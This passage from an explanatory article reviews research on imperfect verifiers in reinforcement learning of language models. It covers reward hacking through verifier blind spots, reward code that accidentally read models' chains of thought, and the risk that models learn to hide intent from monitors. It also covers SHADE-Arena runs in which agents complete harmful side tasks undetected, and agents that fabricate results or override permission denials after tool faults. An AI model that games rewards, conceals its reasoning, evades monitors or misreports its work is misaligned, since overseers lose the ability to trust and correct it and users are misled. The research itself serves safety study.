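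For positive J, Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes how fast a model learns but not its "fate", the accuracy it ends at. Their runs stopped after 1,410 steps with the accuracies still well apart, so the data fit this conclusion but don't establish it. They also estimate that J = 0.5 should roughly double the number of steps. By their equation, that holds for a model that is right about half the time. At 99% accuracy, a model trained with a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.2 (J = 0.5) would learn at only about a ninth of the speed it would with a perfect verifier. A perfect verifier's rewards vary less as wrong answers become rare, so normalisation amplifies the few contrasts that remain. If the verifier keeps rejecting 30% of right answers, the rewards still vary widely and normalisation amplifies those contrasts much less.

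The two rows with J = 0.3 show that J alone doesn't set the speed either. At the untrained model's accuracy, the speed from the equation is a bit more than twice as high for the verifier with no false positives as for the one that accepts 70% of wrong answers, again because of σ. The verifier with no false positives also has the better result in the table.

### Learning from scrambled test results

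Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran similar experiments on larger models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They trained the models on 374 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with three unit tests each, and validated them on another 90. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the reward for an attempt was the share of tests it passed, or −0.25 if it contained no code block. The researchers corrupted the test results during training but used the correct ones for validation.

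In the main design, a single random draw decides whether to invert all the test results for a group of 16 attempts, so that every pass becomes a fail and every fail a pass. In another design, two separate draws decide whether the passes become fails and whether the fails become passes. The table shows the best validation reward that Qwen3 8B reached when both kinds of error were equally common.

| Rate of each error | J | Single draw, mean of 3 to 6 runs | Separate draws, one seed |
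|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.900 | not run |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.888 | 0.892 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 0.892 | 0.899 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 | 0.869 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 | 0.851 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.599 | 0.781 |

Error rates of up to 30% lower scores by about two or three points, but the uncertainty is larger than the paper's title suggests. At two fixed late checkpoints, the 95% interval for the effect of 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it doesn't account for the uncertainty from having only 90 validation problems. Plesner and colleagues say they haven't established a general threshold. In a preliminary test on multiple-choice science questions, with one run per setting, Qwen3 8B improved from 0.540 to about 0.60 whether the noise rate was 0%, 5% or 30%.

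The bottom row needs an explanation, because at J = 0 the test results carry no information about which programs are right. Training still raised the score from 0.487 to 0.781, about 70% of the improvement that correct test results produced.

The penalty for a missing code block, which the researchers left uncorrupted, probably explains most of the improvement. Early in training, the model often ran out of space before it finished its answer. Plesner and colleagues say they can't separate gains in formatting from gains in coding with the records they have. To use invented numbers, a model that scores 0.85 on the answers it finishes but leaves out the code block in a third of its attempts would average 0.85 × 2/3 − 0.25 × 1/3, or about 0.48. If it learned only to finish every answer, it would score 0.85. The example shows how a model can make a large, real improvement while training with a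 verifier that is no better than a coin toss. Its training reward would also rise, from 0.25 to 0.5, as the penalties disappeared.

The 0.781 figure is also the best of about 26 evaluations during training, and it comes from a single random seed. In the single-draw design, the four runs at 50% averaged 0.599 with a standard deviation of 0.113, so results at this noise level depend heavily on chance. This design inverts a whole group at once, which reverses every advantage if there are no penalties. At 50%, it therefore pushes the model in the right direction half the time and in exactly the wrong direction the other half. With separate draws, half of the groups end up with identical test results, and only the formatting penalty distinguishes the attempts in those groups. That may be why separate draws did less damage.

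The full grid of 25 settings can't show whether false positives or false negatives are worse. Penalties aside, swapping the two error rates gives exactly the same distribution of advantages, so any difference between the swapped settings comes from chance.

Inverting whole groups is also a mild form of corruption, because it preserves or reverses the ranking of the attempts but never shuffles it. Over the same training period, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.864 when Plesner and colleagues inverted the results of individual attempts at a rate of 10%, and at 0.891 when they inverted whole groups. The lower figure comes from only two runs.

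They also replaced the unit tests with a language model that judged whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the right answers they saw, but the smaller one had lower precision, meaning that a larger share of the answers it accepted were wrong. They did one run per judge, and each judge graded a different model's answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Still, the theory doesn't predict that random errors with J above zero would make the judge's reward rise while true performance falls.

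### Errors that repeat

Random errors average out, because a wrong program that earns a reward today will probably not earn one next time. But real test suites are usually deterministic, so one that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time. Training can then make that program more common, which changes the false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts. If a model always gets half its answers right, but its wrong answers shift towards those the verifier accepts, the FPR might rise from 0.2 to 0.9. With a true positive rate (TPR) of 1, the observed reward would rise from 0.6 to 0.95 with no gain in accuracy.

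In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested the effect of wrong marking on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always compute correctly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps using verifiers with deliberate blind spots. With a correct verifier, both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

Wrong rejections only delayed learning. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo learned to repeat English words so that the language detector didn't classify its answers as English.

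Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. One verifier accepted any answer close enough to the true sum. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly all the wrong answers, so attempts at the same problem no longer differed in reward, and learning stalled. Another accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it, continued to reason mostly correctly, and levelled off below normal accuracy. When the word was "python", the model began to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. The effect depended on how common the rewarded habit was at the start and whether it tended to accompany right or wrong answers.

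The verifier's error rate before training didn't predict these outcomes. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the tolerance so that the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the true sum, it made fewer errors at the start, but the trained model was worse, probably because one-sided errors push the model steadily towards answers that are too high or too low. The researchers also replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one for some of the training steps. Doing this for one step in ten repaired most of the damage where learning had stalled, but it took one step in two where accuracy had collapsed.

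These cases are reward hacking, and methods that correct for noise are limited in handling them because the errors are not random. *Noise-corrected GRPO*, for example, estimates how often the verifier flips a reward and adjusts the gradient to compensate, but it models the flips as random.

A wrong answer key is equally persistent, because it rewards every attempt that matches its wrong answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* that a wrong key's effect depends on whether the model produces matching answers. A key that contains the model's most common mistake reinforces that mistake, whereas a key with an absurd answer that no attempt matches gives every attempt zero reward and only wastes the problem.

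*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reported large gains in mathematics from training on wrong answers, and even from random rewards. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examined the answers labelled wrong and found that at least 16% were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking software failed to recognise an equivalent form. The evidence that training tolerates wrong answers therefore came partly from correct answers that the code had mislabelled.

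Zhu and Kang removed the problems with correct answer keys and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769. The model's accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than after training on clean data, and no better than after training that rewarded it only for putting its answer in a box. Its average reward was nevertheless 149% higher with the wrong keys, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B had itself generated and so already tended to give as answers. When half the keys were wrong, several proposed improvements to GRPO, including a correction for random noise, did no better than standard GRPO.

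That experiment is artificial, since few real datasets are entirely wrong. But Zhu and Kang also checked 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 372. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

### A leaky test suite

For programming, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) is the best direct test of naturally occurring errors. It compares two sets of tests for the same MBPP problems. The original set has about three tests per problem. The extended set, MBPP+, adds about 105 more, which catch many wrong programs that the original tests accept. One group of training runs rewarded the model for passing the original tests, and the other for passing the added tests. Both groups used the same model, problems, random seeds and amount of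 computation. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, fixing it in writing before seeing the results.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps on 250 problems, with five runs for each set of tests. The models then attempted 292 problems they had not trained on, and the stricter tests graded both groups. The models trained with the stricter tests scored 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). The upper confidence limit on the loss was 0.75 points, well inside the preregistered margin of 1.5.

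During training, however, the reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the stricter ones. A team choosing between them by their training curves would have picked the faulty original tests.

Zhang also showed that an audit that takes little compute can find the leaks before training starts. It draws 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counts how many pass the original tests but fail the added ones. This count predicted where false positives would appear during training, with a Spearman correlation of 0.80 (1 means two rankings agree perfectly). On the training problems the audit flagged as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded attempts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

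The added tests, which were the study's reference standard, have bugs too, so a program that fails them isn't necessarily wrong. Some of these tests reject correct code, and others use inputs that the problem statement rules out. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives recorded in the main experiment and verified 47.57% of them as wrong code, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. The figure was 68.84% under an earlier version of the rules and fell as the audit found more faults in the added tests.

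The wrong programs seem to have come from habits the model had before training. False positives made up about 15% of rewarded attempts throughout training, and the untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output. Zhang calls this selection rather than learned exploitation. It fits the theory's prediction that wrong answers won't multiply when J is positive. The theory also predicts that they will die out, but they didn't in the main experiment.

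Two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, showed similar patterns, with 45.37% and 62.78% of false positives verified as wrong code. In further runs of 800 steps, false positives again did not increase measurably, though a modest increase could easily have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

These results support the claim that the bug doesn't harm the model's ability in this setting. The support is weaker than the small gap suggests, because training raised scores on new problems by only 1.6 to 2.9 points. The data allow for a loss of 0.75 points, which would be a quarter to a half of that gain. A loss equal to the preregistered margin of 1.5 points would be more than half of it. The models were also small and the programs short, and the test hasn't been repeated with larger models or longer tasks.

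Such a bug may become dangerous when a model can exploit it in the same way on every problem. In the arithmetic experiments, one simple habit, such as using a particular word, earned a reward every time. The holes in the MBPP tests differ from problem to problem, so a model would have to learn each one separately. This explanation is an inference, since no experiment has compared the two kinds of error directly. If it is right, a language model judge is a greater risk than a patchy set of unit tests, because its weaknesses are more likely to apply to every problem, and a judge that reads the model's reasoning gives the model even more to exploit.

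Even a leak that doesn't harm the model makes the training reward useless as a measure of ability. Leaks are common. Zhang cites an audit of two public programming benchmarks, which found that 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution. The repair can be fairly small. In the MBPP experiment, fixing the tests for 18 of the 250 training problems would have removed about half of the false positives, though for some of those problems the added tests needed fixing instead.

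## Reward code that reads the model's reasoning

A verifier that marks every answer correctly still has a serious bug if it reads text it was not meant to read. Many recent models write a chain of thought before they answer, and some developers try to prevent the reward code from reading it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that this separation had failed while training models they later released.

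### Why developers keep the two apart

Reinforcement learning shapes a model's reasoning even when the reward depends only on the answer. If an attempt earns a positive advantage, training makes all of its tokens more likely, including those in the chain of thought. But such a reward doesn't favor reasoning that looks respectable, so developers can use the reasoning as evidence of what the model is doing.

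OpenAI gave a monitoring model access to the reasoning, actions and outputs of an agent that was learning to make unit tests pass. The monitor was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. The agent found two reward hacks that affected nearly all the training environments, and both showed up as large spikes in the monitor's detections.

Suppose such an agent can't repair a program, writes in its reasoning that it will hard-code the expected output, and passes the tests. If the reward code uses only the test results, that admission doesn't affect the reward. If a grader reads the admission and deducts points, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it, and the second may be easier. thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes a warning from OpenAI's researchers that training the chain of thought to meet specific criteria may improve performance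 in the short run but "can cause a model to hide its intent". They advise against putting strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning of frontier models.

The usual metrics would not show this. The task reward keeps rising because the model is still learning the tasks, and that reward never depended on whether the reasoning was candid (absorption by irrelevance). The reasoning remains fluent and may even look better than before. A monitor that reads it raises fewer alarms, as it also would if the model had really stopped cheating.

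In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post about Anthropic's leaks, the AI safety group Redwood Research argues that many training problems "can easily be smoothed over by SGD". SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for adjusting a network's weights, but Redwood uses the term loosely for the general pressure in training to look good. That pressure makes the problems hard to notice, though they may still harm the model's behaviour.

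### Anthropic's disclosures

In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to Claude Opus 4.5's system card, which describes the model's testing, to clarify that the company was still avoiding training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

In February 2026, the system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported an exception. Anthropic wrote that a technical error had caused the reward signal to take the reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). These episodes were concentrated later in training, and in all of them a simulated user had asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

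Two months later, Anthropic disclosed a much larger leak in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on April 7 for Claude Mythos Preview. Some training environments had a "technical error that allowed reward code to see chains-of-thought". The error affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, all involving operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, or a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview, though Redwood applies it to all three models. If the share was similar for Opus 4.6, Anthropic had reported a tiny leak in that model's training while missing one at least 800 times as large.

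The problem continued in later models. A reader's comment on Redwood's post cites Anthropic's later disclosures that it affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that technical errors had again exposed the reasoning in "a small fraction of episodes". Redwood attributes an earlier case, in Claude Opus 4, to unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training at all.

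The leaked reasoning could change the reward only if the reward code used it, so the 8% is an upper limit on the share of episodes in which this could have happened. The true share is unknown. Anthropic confirms that the code with access to the reasoning included preference models, which score how good a response is, "in some cases". Another reader argued that the leak was harmless because a program that checks whether an office task is complete has no use for the model's reasoning. The reply was that many environments also use a grader model, which would naturally mark down a stated intention to cheat.

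### Looking for an effect in the Claude models

Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the leak significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but it thinks the leak could plausibly have had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or reason without showing its work.

In one test, Anthropic looked for hidden codes in Opus 4.6's reasoning. It trained the base model on 11,000 mathematics transcripts, using either the original reasoning or a paraphrase by another model. A paraphrase should destroy any information encoded in word choice or punctuation, but the two versions scored about the same on competition problems. Mythos Preview passed a similar test. These results are good evidence against a secret code in mathematical reasoning, but this kind of test can't detect omissions. If a model has learned not to write a certain sentence, that sentence is missing from both the original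 and the paraphrase.

SHADE-Arena is more relevant to omissions. In this test, an agent has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 gave away the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Mythos Preview completed the side task undetected in about 3.8% of its runs with long chains of thought, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. Either a leak or greater ability could explain both changes.

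In February, Anthropic suggested two other causes for the Opus 4.6 result. The model had trained on reasoning text from earlier models, and it sometimes wrote reasoning-like text in its visible answers, which training does grade. Anthropic didn't mention the larger leak, which it had not yet reported. An unnoticed bug can distort both a result and the explanation for it.

The UK AI Security Institute measured how well three models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. A model that can do this easily is better able to hide something.

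| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning | Instructions obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% | 78% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | "a small fraction" | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | far below 7.8% | 30% |

The most exposed model has the most control, but the two models with little exposure differ widely in control, so exposure can't be the only factor. The Institute also found that better prompts considerably raised the scores of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. According to the comment on Redwood's post, exposure fell sharply between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but there was no significant change in SHADE-Arena results or in a test of how often the reasoning mentions the steps a solution requires. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the leak, since the models differ in many other ways.

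Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that the accidental leaks are not the main cause. It thinks a more important cause is the weak boundary between a Claude model's private reasoning and its visible answers, which lets training on the answers also affect the reasoning. It also expects such training to change what a model tends to write down more than what it can work out without writing.

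Any effect of the leaks could persist after the bug is fixed. Anthropic trains new models on transcripts from older ones, and says this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A later model could therefore learn to leave such content out even if its own reward code is correct.

### OpenAI's scan of past runs

OpenAI found its leak by building a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought and running it on past training runs. The scan showed that grader models had read the reasoning during part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader was used in 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood, which responded with *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT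 during RL”*.

In its earlier post about Anthropic, Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake, noting that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave. Candid-looking reasoning is evidently weak evidence that the reward code doesn't read it.

OpenAI concluded that the leak was unlikely to have had substantial effects, based mainly on two findings. First, it compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. Their scores agreed about as often as those of two graders that couldn't see it but had slightly different prompts. Second, its monitorability score, which measures how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning, stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but did not repeat this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

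Redwood Research mostly agrees. It says the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models, because a large effect would have shown up. But its confidence depends partly on trusting OpenAI, which answered Redwood's most important questions but withheld some of the supporting evidence. Redwood says the case would not convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

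### Small effects over a long run

Redwood is still concerned about effects too small for OpenAI's tests to detect. If two graders with different prompts already disagree on, say, 3% of episodes, comparing them can't rule out that access to the reasoning changes the grade on another 1%. Over a long training run, even an effect that small might become a lasting habit in the model.

In one of Redwood's hypothetical scenarios, the model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the episodes that the affected grader scores, and the grader lowers the reward only in those episodes. The model learns to leave out such remarks, but the rest of its reasoning doesn't change, so the monitorability score stays the same.

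For GPT-5.4 Thinking, 0.1% of 1.5% is 15 episodes in a million. Redwood's review gives 150 in a million, which is ten times too high and would be correct for 1%. If the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses it might have, the scenario affects about 150 million of them. Redwood argues that a frontier run may be so large that even the fraction it calculated would involve more reinforcement learning than almost all the research on how quickly such training damages monitorability. The correction weakens this argument, but outsiders can't check whether it still holds because the real size of the run is a commercial secret.

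Redwood assumes that a small influence on the reward has a proportionally small effect on the model, as in the simplest policy gradient methods. GRPO can behave differently because it normalises rewards within each group. Suppose eight attempts all solve a problem and earn 1, but the grader takes 0.01 off one of them because its reasoning mentions a shortcut. The standard deviation is about 0.0033, so the penalised attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had failed the task and the other seven had passed. On problems the model nearly always solves, a tiny deduction for candid reasoning could therefore affect training as much as a wrong answer. Whether this happened in the affected runs depends on how the companies normalise rewards.

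OpenAI ran experiments on how much training it takes to change a model's reasoning. In all but one, the reward depended on the reasoning in more samples than it had for any of the affected released models. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But training might change rare admissions of bad intentions at a very different rate.

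Redwood puts the probability that the leak suppressed such admissions at about 3%. If it did, Redwood expects that a monitor would still catch most harmful actions, because the model would probably reason openly about carrying them out. But the developers would have lost early evidence that the model had bad goals.

### Auditing a random sample

The simplest check that Redwood proposes is to read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. If the reasoning is visible in a share p of episodes, the probability that a random sample of n includes at least one of them is

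1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.08 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. The table applies the formula to three of the leaks.

| Leak | Share of episodes | Chance of at least one in 100 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, smaller error | 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises an exposed chain of thought, which requires knowing that it shouldn't be there. An auditor who knows this but overlooks half of the exposed episodes would still have a 98% chance of catching a leak that affects 8% of episodes.

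Sampling by environment makes more sense for rare leaks. Anthropic's smaller error occurred only with one kind of request, so most episodes in a random sample would be irrelevant. If a faulty environment exposes the reasoning every time, reading one episode from each environment will find the fault, however few episodes that environment contributes. Redwood also suggests paying extra attention to the end of training, which may have more influence on the finished model.

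Redwood estimates that it would have taken a few person-hours to notice the larger leak in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, before it affected Mythos Preview, and a couple of person-weeks to build a process that catches most faulty environments before training. It suspects that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them, but it calls this explanation wild speculation.

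### Changing only the reasoning

Reading the reward code's inputs shows whether it receives the reasoning, but not whether the reasoning changes the score. Redwood's other proposal tests this directly. An engineer takes a finished episode, changes only the chain of thought, and runs the reward code on both versions. If the code is deterministic, any difference in the score proves that the reasoning affects the reward.

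Grader models are harder to test because they may score the same text differently each time. The engineer has to grade both versions repeatedly and check whether their averages differ by more than this variation would explain. If single scores have a standard deviation of σ and each version is graded n times, the standard error of the difference between the averages is σ√(2/n). With a σ of half a point on a ten-point scale and 25 gradings of each version, the standard error is about 0.14 points, so a shift of one point would be obvious.

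A grader that reacts only occasionally is much harder to detect. In another of Redwood's scenarios, seeing the reasoning moves the score by one point in 1% of episodes, an average shift of 0.01 points. With the same σ, each version would need about 20,000 gradings, spread over many episodes, for that shift to be twice the standard error.

The choice of edit can greatly reduce the number of gradings needed. If a grader penalizes only admissions of cheating or a desire for power, paraphrasing ordinary reasoning will rarely change the score. Inserting such an admission into otherwise identical episodes tests for that penalty directly, and a few dozen gradings may be enough. The edited episodes have to pass through the same code that prepares the grader's input in training, because a separate test script might not contain the bug. If the reward deliberately includes a length penalty, both versions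 need the same number of tokens, or the test will report a leak that isn't there.

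## Tools that return wrong results

The bugs described so far affect a model during training. Tools can also fail after training, when the model is working as an agent. The model writes a call, such as a database query. The software around it runs the query and adds the result to the model's context, the text it reads before writing more. The model uses that text to plan its next step, and the loop repeats until it gives an answer.

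If a database query fails with the message "database is locked", the model can read the message and try again, but if it returns only half of the rows in the usual format, nothing in the context shows that the result is incomplete. This is a silent tool error, which *RITE* (2026), a test of e-commerce agents, defines as a wrong result that fits the expected format and raises no exception. Typical examples are a product mixed up with a near-duplicate, a shifted number and an out-of-date record.

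*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, argues that a silent failure is a property of the whole chain of agent, wrapper code, API and tool. For example, a database can work correctly while the wrapper passes on only the first page of its results.

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites a production incident in which an agent mistook a stored web error page for real content and wrote a confident analysis based on it. In that system, people first discovered 70% of silent failures by reading the output.

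### A broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) asked five models to solve problems such as 9 × (20 + 7) and gave them the output of a calculator that changed a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign. Accuracy fell by up to 47% compared with the models' best results without a calculator. The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it.

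Yet when Sun and colleagues asked only whether to accept or reject the calculator's output, GPT-4 was right more than 90% of the time. Spotting a wrong result was evidently easier than also correcting it. These are old models, and they had only the calculator's output to examine. Later studies put the wrong result in the middle of a longer task.

### Loud and quiet failures

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, used 24 multi-step tasks from a public benchmark, in which agents manage files, book travel or trade shares in simulated environments. The six models were a reasoning model and an ordinary one from each of three families, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen. Besides a condition with no fault, there were four injected faults:

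- Timeout: the call fails with a timeout error.
- Missing tool: the software reports that the tool is unavailable.
- Schema drift: the software rejects an argument as unknown, as if someone had renamed it.
- Silent corruption: the call succeeds, but the content is wrong. For example, a number is off by 20% to 60%, or a list is missing an item.

Each model attempted every task twice in each condition, and the two Claude models repeated every trial with an extra instruction, for a total of 1,920 trials. In 226 of them, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault, which left 1,694 for analysis. The fault corrupted only one result per trial, so an agent that repeated the call would have received the right value.

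A separate model then read the call, the result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched a human annotator's on 86% of a sample.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run reached the usual end state |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Schema drift | 91.2% | 59.2% |
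| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents treated 91.3% of the explicit errors as problems, and the rate barely varied with the type of error. They treated 58.8% of the silently corrupted results as problems, but this overstates how many they noticed, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked. If they raise false alarms equally often on corrupted results, the share of corruptions they noticed is (58.8 − 26.8)/(100 − 26.8), or about 44%. The same correction gives 88% for explicit errors.

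Kraishan concludes that agents watch for error messages and pay less attention to content. Reading an error message takes no special knowledge, but noticing that a fuel reading exceeds the tank's capacity requires the agent to compare two facts.

### Why the end state looked normal

The last column of the table shows how often the simulated files, bookings and balances ended up exactly as they did in a separate fault-free run by the same model. Because the models' output is partly random, even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Corrupted runs matched 60.4% of the time, a difference well within random variation. An engineer watching this metric would have no reason to suspect that each corrupted run had received a false value. The runs absorbed the faults, and much of this was probably absorption by irrelevance.

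A run can count as a match even if the agent gives the user a wrong answer. The corruption changed only what the agent read, and the metric covers only what the agent did to the environment. For example, if a user asks how much fuel a car has and the tool reports 14 gallons when there are 10, the agent tells the user 14. The simulated car still has 10 gallons, as in the fault-free run, so the run counts as a match.

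The metric could also miss a moderate amount of real damage, because more than a third of fault-free pairs disagreed. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate at which agents reached the usual end state. Agents reached that state in 55.6% of trials when they treated the fault as a problem and in 55.7% when they didn't. That comparison mixes different faults, but the benefit of noticing was still too small to be statistically significant when Kraishan controlled for both the fault and the model.

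Panthi and Abdelfattah saw something similar on another benchmark, ToolMaze. They injected eight kinds of fault modelled on production incidents, and agents still completed 65% to 67.5% of the tasks, about the same as on a different set of tasks without faults. Among the runs where the wrong value could be traced, it spread to later steps in roughly one in five, and about two thirds of the runs where it spread still passed.

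Kraishan also compared each reasoning model with its non-reasoning counterpart. The reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both differences were clearest for Qwen, and neither was statistically significant for DeepSeek. The two kinds of model recovered about equally often. The reasoning models may have noticed more faults than these figures suggest, because the measure depends on what the agent wrote, and an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as not noticing. That could explain why they changed course more often despite appearing to notice less.

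### Partial data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* graded the final answers from 2,100 runs by four agents on 30 tasks. The agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server, and the researchers injected nine types of fault. A separate model compared each answer with the known correct answer and classed it as correct, fabricated or an honest failure, in which the agent gave no result or said that it couldn't get one. The table shows five of the nine types of fault.

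| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

In one run, a tool returned half the rows in a sales file. The agent added them up correctly but reported the result, $32,000, as total revenue "across all rows". The true total was $48,750.

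The 38.3% probably understates the danger of partial data, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. For example, a result with a single row had nothing to cut.

Across all faults, fabrication ranged from 5.5% of runs for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Greater ability did not reliably prevent it. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of runs with partial data, and Claude Haiku 4.5 found the correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often overall.

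To test whether the content of the tool's response was responsible, the researchers kept the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after an explicit denial. The rate fell only from 37% to 33% for Llama-3.1-8B, but from 25% to zero for DeepSeek-V4.

Fabrication was most common when agents barely retried the broken tool. When a fault persisted and produced a visible error, agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs where they retried the same call at most once, compared with 7.0% of runs where they retried it at least three times. After receiving partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs.

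The low score for denied permissions has a different cause. The test software stopped agents from changing file permissions. When the researchers lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The benchmark counts changing the permissions as recovery. In a real system, however, somebody may have denied access to the file on purpose, and a score based on correct answers would reward the agent for overriding that decision.

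### Doubts that never reach the user

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, looked at models' reasoning as well as their answers. They tested 14 models with a web search, a code executor for arithmetic, and a sub-agent (a second model) that summarised documents. They let each tool produce a normal result, then altered the key part.

The adoption rate is how often the altered content appeared in the final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on only the questions the model could answer correctly without the tool.

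| Tool | Alteration | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | False claim in place of a main claim | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | Number wrong by a factor of up to 2, half with the sign flipped | 35.5% | 33.5% |

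The unrelated answers could be absurd. One set of search results named "11" as the chancellor of Germany.

The 68.0% override rate partly reflects reasonable behaviour. The researchers had edited the search results so that none gave the right answer, and a model's knowledge goes out of date, so developers would often want an agent to trust the web over its memory. But the rate was still 53.9% for facts that never change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

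Four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems on their own, but adopted the executor's wrong number on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve. Across six models, the adoption rate was 40.2% when the wrong numbers came from the tool and 1.8% when the same numbers came from the user. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, including whether the model had a tool at all.

In a smaller test on 90 search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the plausible wrong answer about half the time, with override rates of 33% to 40%.

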